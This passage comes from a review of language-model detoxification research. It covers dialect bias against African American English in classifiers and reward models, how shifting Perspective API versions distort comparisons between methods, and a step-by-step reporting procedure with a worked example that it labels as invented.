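The reward models also scored WAE versions of the answers higher than AAE versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, so tuning a chat model with these reward models would discourage it from replying in the user's dialect. But the converted text may have scored poorly because it reads oddly. In an earlier test, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of text produced by the spelling rules at only 3.01 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored WAE higher, nine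 scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. That test is also limited because the texts had no prompts and most came from social media, unlike the answers that reward models normally score. The evidence for a general preference against AAE is therefore mixed, and the evidence for the drop in accuracy comes only from converted text.

If a reward model is biased, tuning can magnify the bias. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from a reward model, the ideal tuned model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose β is 0.1 and an AAE answer gets a reward 0.5 lower than a WAE answer with the same meaning. The odds of the AAE answer relative to the WAE answer then fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Real training usually stops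 short of this ideal. Mire and colleagues tested only the reward models, so the effect on finished chat models is unknown.

### Better labels and classifiers

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect takes little effort, and in the experiment by Sap and colleagues it reduced the share of African American English (AAE) tweets rated as offensive to someone by 9 percentage points. The lower share isn't necessarily more accurate, because three-quarters of the crowdworkers identified as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so we don't know how much its errors would have fallen.

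Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, corrected existing labels instead. They assumed that an AAE tweet and its WAE translation should have the same label. They had GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets that annotators had labeled toxic, and ran a classifier on the translations. If the classifier labeled a translation non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to match. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12 percent. The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84 percent of them on average.

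They then trained a new classifier on the corrected data and compared it with classifiers that used other remedies. One remedy was a training method that discourages a classifier from relying on dialect. Another was to train only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier to label correctly. The last two columns show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race.

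| Training | False positives on AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training against dialect cues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best. It reduced false positives on AAE tweets by about a quarter and the difference between the two groups of authors by about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, which is still substantial. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on toxic tweets, fell only from 92.3 to 91.6. But the false positive rates rely on test labels that contain the same annotator bias.

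Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using their translation method in practice. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and the model can add or remove toxic language when it translates. They recommend translations by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts.

Relabeling by dialect also does not help with identity mentions. Training on the hardest third of the data helped more, lowering the false positive rate on tweets with inoffensive identity mentions from 10.2 to 6.3 percent without reducing overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found no single method that worked best for every kind of bias.

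Welbl and colleagues write that the trade-off between low toxicity and coverage of minorities is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly if researchers develop less biased classifiers. That is reasonable, since a filter that never flagged harmless AAE should suppress less of it. But Zhou and colleagues measured errors in classifiers, not language models. To test the claim, someone would have to detoxify one language model with the original classifier and another with the corrected one, then compare their loss gaps at the same level of human-judged toxicity.

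### Keeping toxic data and steering later

Developers could also leave toxic text in the training data and suppress toxicity afterward. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. Its internal direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other features, so steering away from toxicity changes those too. The paper measures this overlap, called entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine similarity between the toxicity direction and any other feature's direction. For example, if the toxicity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction for text about gay people, each unit of steering away from toxicity would also shift the model 0.6 units away from that subject.

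To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for extreme content. They then steered 30 attention heads in each model at several strengths. Below, toxicity is the average Perspective score multiplied by 100, and loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| 4chan share of training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
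|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The fair comparison is between rows with similar losses. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and its loss was lower. At higher strengths, the advantage remained on ToxiGen but disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts, where 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 is about as good as 13.3 at a loss of 2.88. The model with 10 percent 4chan data was also less toxic after DPO, scoring 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts compared with 29.7 for the clean model, at almost equal loss.

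Li and colleagues didn't measure loss by dialect or group, so these results don't show that the approach spares minority language. Keeping more text avoids the damage that filters and blocklists cause. But 4chan posts may well mention minorities mainly to attack them, which could strengthen the model's association between identity mentions and toxicity. Adding harmless text by and about the same groups to the training data would be useful, and measuring the model's loss on such text could show whether it helped.

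### Harms on both sides

Xu and colleagues argue that lost coverage harms people. AAE speakers may have to code-switch, or change to standard English, to get good results from a system. This is inconvenient, and they can see that the product wasn't made for them, which may discourage them from using it. A system that avoids discussing a person's identity can also add to stigma. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They didn't measure any of these effects on users, but Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some AAE speakers described frustration with language technology and the extra work of code-switching.

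One argument for accepting some loss of coverage is that the same groups suffer most from toxic text. Sap and colleagues note that toxic language mainly targets minorities and can lead to violence against them. Detoxification may benefit AAE speakers in particular. In the human ratings by Welbl and colleagues, the strictest training filter reduced toxicity slightly more on AAE prompts than on WAE prompts, but the samples were too small to establish a real difference.

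Reclaimed slurs are the hardest case. Members of a group may use such a word among themselves without offense, but Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and can't safely do the same. They acknowledge that a rule against using these words would be wrong for some applications. If a developer adopts the rule, loss will inevitably rise somewhat, because a model that almost never writes a word must also assign it a low probability in human text. The model could still predict the rest of the tweet well, though, and the rule doesn't justify a higher loss on those other words.

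The argument for protection is also stronger for what a model writes than for what it understands. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less desirable than one that used standard English, so some users may not miss AAE in the replies. They would still need the model to understand their questions. When a filter removes a harmless greeting in AAE or an article about a same-sex wedding, it protects no one from abuse. For borderline cases, Mire and colleagues want AAE speakers to have the power to decide how systems handle their dialect, and stress that these speakers' preferences vary.

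## What to report beside a toxicity score

A developer weighing protection from abuse against lost coverage needs measurements of both that other people can repeat. The toxicity score is often the hardest to repeat, because most of the published scores discussed above come from Perspective, which Jigsaw has changed without notice and is about to close.

### Scores from a changing classifier

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective, so new results can't be fairly compared with old ones.

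Such comparisons were unreliable well before the closure. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts and found 49 percent fewer toxic prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Some changes corrected obvious errors. For example, the score for a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Prompts with words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent among those that became non-toxic, so retraining probably changed scores more for some subjects than for others.

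The team also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed.

Mixed versions can also make a detoxification method appear to backfire. In a 2026 table by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, DAPT and PPLM look more toxic than the unmodified GPT-2. The same rows appeared a year earlier in the TRACE paper, where Weng and colleagues say they took most results from prior work.

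*Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) provides an independent check because it scored all its systems with one version of Perspective. It reused the continuations that earlier teams had generated with DAPT, GeDi and PPLM, and reran DExperts. Each cell below gives expected maximum toxicity, then toxicity probability.

| System | DExperts paper, 2021 | Goodtriever paper, 2023 | LTLA paper, 2026 |
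|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527, 0.520 | 0.39, 0.25 | 0.385, 0.254 |
| PPLM | 0.520, 0.518 | 0.38, 0.24 | 0.520, 0.518 |
| DAPT | 0.428, 0.360 | 0.27, 0.09 | 0.428, 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.363, 0.217 | 0.24, 0.06 | 0.363, 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.314, 0.128 | 0.21, 0.02 | 0.314, 0.128 |

The GPT-2 figures in the last column match the 2023 scores, and the other four rows are identical to those of 2021, so mixed classifier versions are almost certainly the explanation, though neither the TRACE nor the LTLA paper gives it. DAPT lowers GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity by about 31 percent when one version is used throughout, but appears to raise it by 11 percent in the mixed table.

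Mixing scores from different versions of Perspective also exaggerates the newest method's advantage. LTLA's toxicity probability of 0.015 is far below the 0.128 for DExperts, but only slightly below the 0.02 that DExperts received in 2023. This comparison is rough because LTLA's score may come from yet another version of Perspective, but most of its apparent lead over DExperts probably comes from changes in the classifier.

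No single conversion factor can correct such a table, because between 2021 and 2023 toxicity probability fell by a factor of about 2 for GPT-2 and PPLM but by a factor of 4 for DAPT. Correcting it requires rescoring the texts, which is possible only if the original team released them.

### Choosing a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. Detoxify has public weights, so an evaluator can keep a copy, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data and warn that it is biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". With Llama Guard, the evaluator defines harmful text in a prompt, so two teams with different prompts are measuring different things.

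For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. They have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, only as a historical reference. The archive contains record identifiers without the texts, so users must obtain the original data sets. Evaluators could then score the same texts with a replacement classifier and compare its scores with Perspective's, especially on texts that are in AAE or mention identity groups.

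Human labels needn't cover every output. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 outputs. Annotators read 100 of the flagged outputs and find 40 toxic, then read 400 of the others and find 2 toxic. The estimated share of toxic outputs is

0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 0.017

or 1.7 percent, compared with the classifier's 3 percent. This estimate stays comparable after a change of classifier, provided the annotators and their instructions stay the same. It is imprecise, because a large part of it depends on two toxic texts among the 400, so a careful evaluator would read more of the unflagged outputs.

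### A reporting procedure

The steps below are listed in the order in which to do them. Any recommendation without a cited source is an inference from the experiments described above.

1. Fix the classifier and record its version, its threshold and the date of scoring. Hartmann and colleagues recommend this because a score without a version can't be checked later. They also want the classifier to be independent of the system it grades. LTLA's developers used Perspective both to train their method's toxicity classifier and to grade the result, so the method may have earned credit for learning Perspective's mistakes.

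2. Run the original model with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit as the detoxified one, because any difference in these can pass for an effect of detoxification. For older methods, Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring released outputs and treating the scores of unreleased ones as outdated. Protocols differ more than their shared names suggest. HELM draws 5 continuations per prompt instead of 25, so a model that is toxic 2.6 percent of the time would have a toxicity probability of 0.12 there instead of 0.48.

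3. Test several steering strengths and compare methods at equal toxicity. Otherwise the method with the most aggressive default setting tends to win. Weng and colleagues set a precedent by plotting toxicity against perplexity as they raised TRACE's strength from 1 to 1.8.

4. Report external perplexity as a median and a 95th percentile, and distinct-n both within and across prompts, with the average output length. Perplexity alone can miss loops, and distinct-n alone can reward gibberish.

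5. Have people rate topicality, as Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, because a fluent and varied text can still ignore its prompt.

6. Report loss gaps for each dialect and group, together with mention rates and refusal rates, because a small loss gap, as Welbl and colleagues warn, doesn't prove fairness.

7. Give a confidence interval for every figure, because many of these tests use small samples.

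8. State how many outputs were empty or discarded, and include them in the main results, because users would have received them.

9. Ask speakers of a dialect to rate the continuations of prompts in that dialect. Zhou and colleagues recommend AAE speakers or experts for labeling training data, and the same reasoning applies to rating outputs, since other raters may mistake good AAE for bad English. Hartmann and colleagues add that evaluators should publish systematic disagreement between groups of raters instead of averaging it away.

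10. Release the outputs with their scores and the code, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. Later teams can then rescore them with whatever classifier they use.

For the third step, an evaluator can interpolate between tested settings. If one detoxification strength gives a toxicity probability of 0.14 with 20 percent of outputs off topic, and the next gives 0.08 with 32 percent, the estimate for a probability of 0.10 is about 28 percent off topic. Finding the strength that gives 0.10 and testing it directly is safer, because quality can collapse suddenly between two settings.

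Published results include some useful comparisons at nearly equal toxicity. In the CausalDetox experiments, Wang and colleagues steered 18 attention heads of Vicuna-7B at strengths of 5 and 10. Doubling the strength lowered average toxicity only from 0.348 to 0.343, but it raised perplexity from 13.9 to 19.7 and lowered the fluency rating from 1.78 to 1.66.

In an even clearer case from the Goodtriever experiments, Pozzobon and colleagues trained two versions of DExperts on different sets of comments. Both had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21. The first had a perplexity of 27.15 and the second had 23.11, lower than GPT-2's 24.66. But the second version's distinct-3 was 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the first, so it had probably become repetitive or started writing shorter texts. A reader who saw only toxicity and perplexity would still choose it.

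### Confidence intervals

Evaluators usually compute an interval for these measures with the bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then compute the measure on that sample. They repeat both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Each draw should take a whole prompt with all 25 of its continuations, because continuations of the same prompt resemble each other. In the extreme case where a model goes off topic on either all 25 continuations of a prompt or none, an evaluator who treats them as independent will report an interval five times too narrow. This is because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent observations. When comparing two models, the evaluator should use the same prompts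 for both in each draw and compute the difference between their results.

Confidence intervals matter most for small human evaluations. Wang and colleagues report that human raters found 18.4 percent of outputs toxic, down from 24.0 percent, and describe this as a 23.3 percent reduction that confirms the automatic scores. With 60 outputs from each system, the difference is about three outputs. If the samples are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 9, so the ratings are compatible with the automatic result but can't confirm it.

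### A worked comparison

The following results are invented. An evaluator tested two methods on 2,000 prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. Raters judged topicality on 400 continuations per system, and speakers of African American English (AAE) judged another 200 continuations of AAE prompts. The loss gaps come from 1,000 sentence pairs. The second column for method A shows its results at a lower strength, chosen to match method B's toxicity. The ± values are 95 percent intervals.

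| Measure | Original | A, default | A, weaker | B, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.40 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |
| External perplexity, median | 22 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| External perplexity, 95th percentile | 70 | 310 | 190 | 85 |
| Distinct-2 within prompts | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Distinct-2 across prompts | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Empty outputs | 0% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
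| On topic | 88 ± 3% | 66 ± 5% | 72 ± 4% | 85 ± 3% |
| Acceptable to AAE speakers | 80 ± 6% | 45 ± 7% | 52 ± 7% | 76 ± 6% |
| Harmless mentions of gay people per 10,000 outputs | 50 ± 8 | 14 ± 4 | 20 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Loss gap on WAE | – | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Loss gap on AAE | – | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| AAE gap minus WAE gap | – | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.05 |

Method A has a lower toxicity score than method B at its default setting, and the intervals rule out chance as the reason. But the difference is much smaller for a user who reads one reply. If continuations are independent, A's score of 0.06 corresponds to about 2.5 toxic replies per 1,000, and B's 0.10 to about 4.2. The original model writes about 20. Choosing A over B therefore prevents fewer than two toxic replies per 1,000, but increases the number of off-topic replies from 150 to 340.

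Median perplexity and distinct-2 within prompts are almost the same for both methods, so an evaluator who reported only those would have missed the damage. The 95th percentile of perplexity suggests that A sometimes produces gibberish, and its low distinct-2 across prompts suggests that it gives stock replies. Reading the outputs would confirm or rule out both problems.

Method A does worse than B even at its weaker setting, where the two have the same toxicity probability. It stays on topic less often and writes fewer than half as many harmless texts about gay people. Its perplexity on AAE rises by 73 percent, compared with 17 percent for B. A's stronger default setting is therefore not the only reason it looks worse.

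Method B is the better choice here, though the table doesn't show that it is harmless. Its rating from AAE speakers is 4 points below the original's, and with samples of this size the true change could be anywhere from a 12-point loss to a 4-point gain. If B will serve many AAE speakers, the developer should collect more ratings before release.

A strict toxicity limit for the product could also change the decision. If the limit were 0.06, the evaluator would strengthen B until it met the limit and then measure everything again. If B couldn't meet it, A would be the only candidate, and the developer would have to decide whether to release a model that ignores a third of its prompts. A single weighted score would hide that decision, because a large enough drop in toxicity could offset any loss to a small group.

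### Comparing different architectures

The procedure needs some changes when the methods run on different base models. Loss per token is no longer comparable, because each model family has its own tokenizer. Suppose model X splits a 60-byte sentence into 12 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and model Y splits it into 15 tokens with an average loss of 2.6. Y has the lower perplexity, 13.5 compared with 20.1. But the total loss is 36 nats for X and 39 for Y, so X gave the sentence a higher probability.

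Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the problem:

loss per byte = total loss on the text / number of bytes in the text

This gives 0.60 nats for X and 0.65 for Y. Loss gaps also need to be measured per byte. If detoxification adds 3 nats to each model's total loss, the damage is equal, but the gap per token is 0.25 nats for X and 0.20 for Y. The gap per byte is 0.05 nats for both.

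Measuring loss per byte doesn't make losses on different texts comparable, however. An emoji usually takes at least four bytes, so a tweet with many emoji can have a low loss per byte for reasons unrelated to its dialect. For paired AAE and WAE sentences, it is still better to compare dialects by the total loss on each sentence.

External perplexity needs the same scorer for all systems. Wang and colleagues computed perplexity with the base language model, so the figures for their LLaMA, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen models aren't directly comparable. To avoid favoring one model family, an evaluator can choose a scorer unrelated to any of the tested models and compare each detoxified model with its original. If perplexity rises from 18 to 22 for one model and from 26 to 29 for another, the increases are 22 and 12 percent, so detoxification did less harm to the second model by this measure, even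 though its perplexity is higher. Repeating the test with a second scorer would show whether the ranking depends on the scorer.

Some detoxification methods can't be applied to a new model unchanged. DExperts needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could use it to steer GPT-3 Ada through a service that revealed just the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. But DExperts combines the logits of the base model and two helper models token by token, so all three must share a vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 do, though models from different developers usually don't.

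Methods that read or edit hidden states depend even more on the base model. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier when they moved to a larger GPT-2. LTLA reads a hidden state of 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large and 1,536 in Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained a separate component for each. CausalDetox must select attention heads separately for each model, and the recommended number of heads ranges from 5 for Mistral to 36 for LLaMA and Qwen.

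Goodtriever, a method from Pozzobon and colleagues, compares hidden states to find similar contexts in two collections of comments, one toxic and one harmless. It then adjusts the next-token probabilities using the words that followed those contexts in each collection. Pozzobon and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It reduced toxicity in all three families but needed some tuning to work well on OPT.

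A detoxification method may do poorly on a new architecture only because nobody tuned it for that architecture. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning runs on each model and reports that number. It also reports how much retraining each method needs, since a method that needs new components for every model is less practical, even if it scores well.

### What four papers from 2026 report

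Recent detoxification papers follow parts of this procedure. The table shows what the CausalDetox and LTLA papers include in their main detoxification results.

| Measure | CausalDetox | LTLA |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Detoxify | Perspective |
| Several steering strengths | Yes | No |
| Perplexity of outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Distinct-n | No | Yes |
| Human ratings | 60 outputs per system | No |
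| Topicality | No | No |
| Mention or refusal rates by group | No | No |
| Loss gap by dialect or group | No | No |

Wang and colleagues tested more steering strengths and added ratings by people and a language model. Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured variety, but they call the drop in GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.015 a reduction in "average toxicity" in one place and in "maximum toxicity" in another. A reader who took the first label literally would think GPT-2's typical continuation scored 0.254. Giving the formula for each measure would prevent this misreading.

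The other two papers do different steps well. Saglam and Kalogerias reran every baseline and reported external perplexity. Shao and colleagues tested general knowledge and disclosed the shorter and empty replies, but relied mainly on automatic metrics.

None of the four appears to compare loss on AAE and WAE before and after detoxification. Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use text about minority groups to measure how toxic the output is, not how well the model covers those groups. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse their method to censor marginalized voices, but they don't report figures for separate groups in their main results.

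The steering paper's own benchmark, ParaTox, could be used to measure part of this lost coverage. It pairs toxic sentences, many of them about minorities, with non-toxic paraphrases. Comparing the original and steered models' loss on the paraphrases would give a gap for each group without requiring new text. But Vicuna-13B, a language model, wrote the paraphrases, so the results would provide little evidence of how the models handle writing by people in these groups. A dialect test would still need African American English (AAE) sentences from human speakers.
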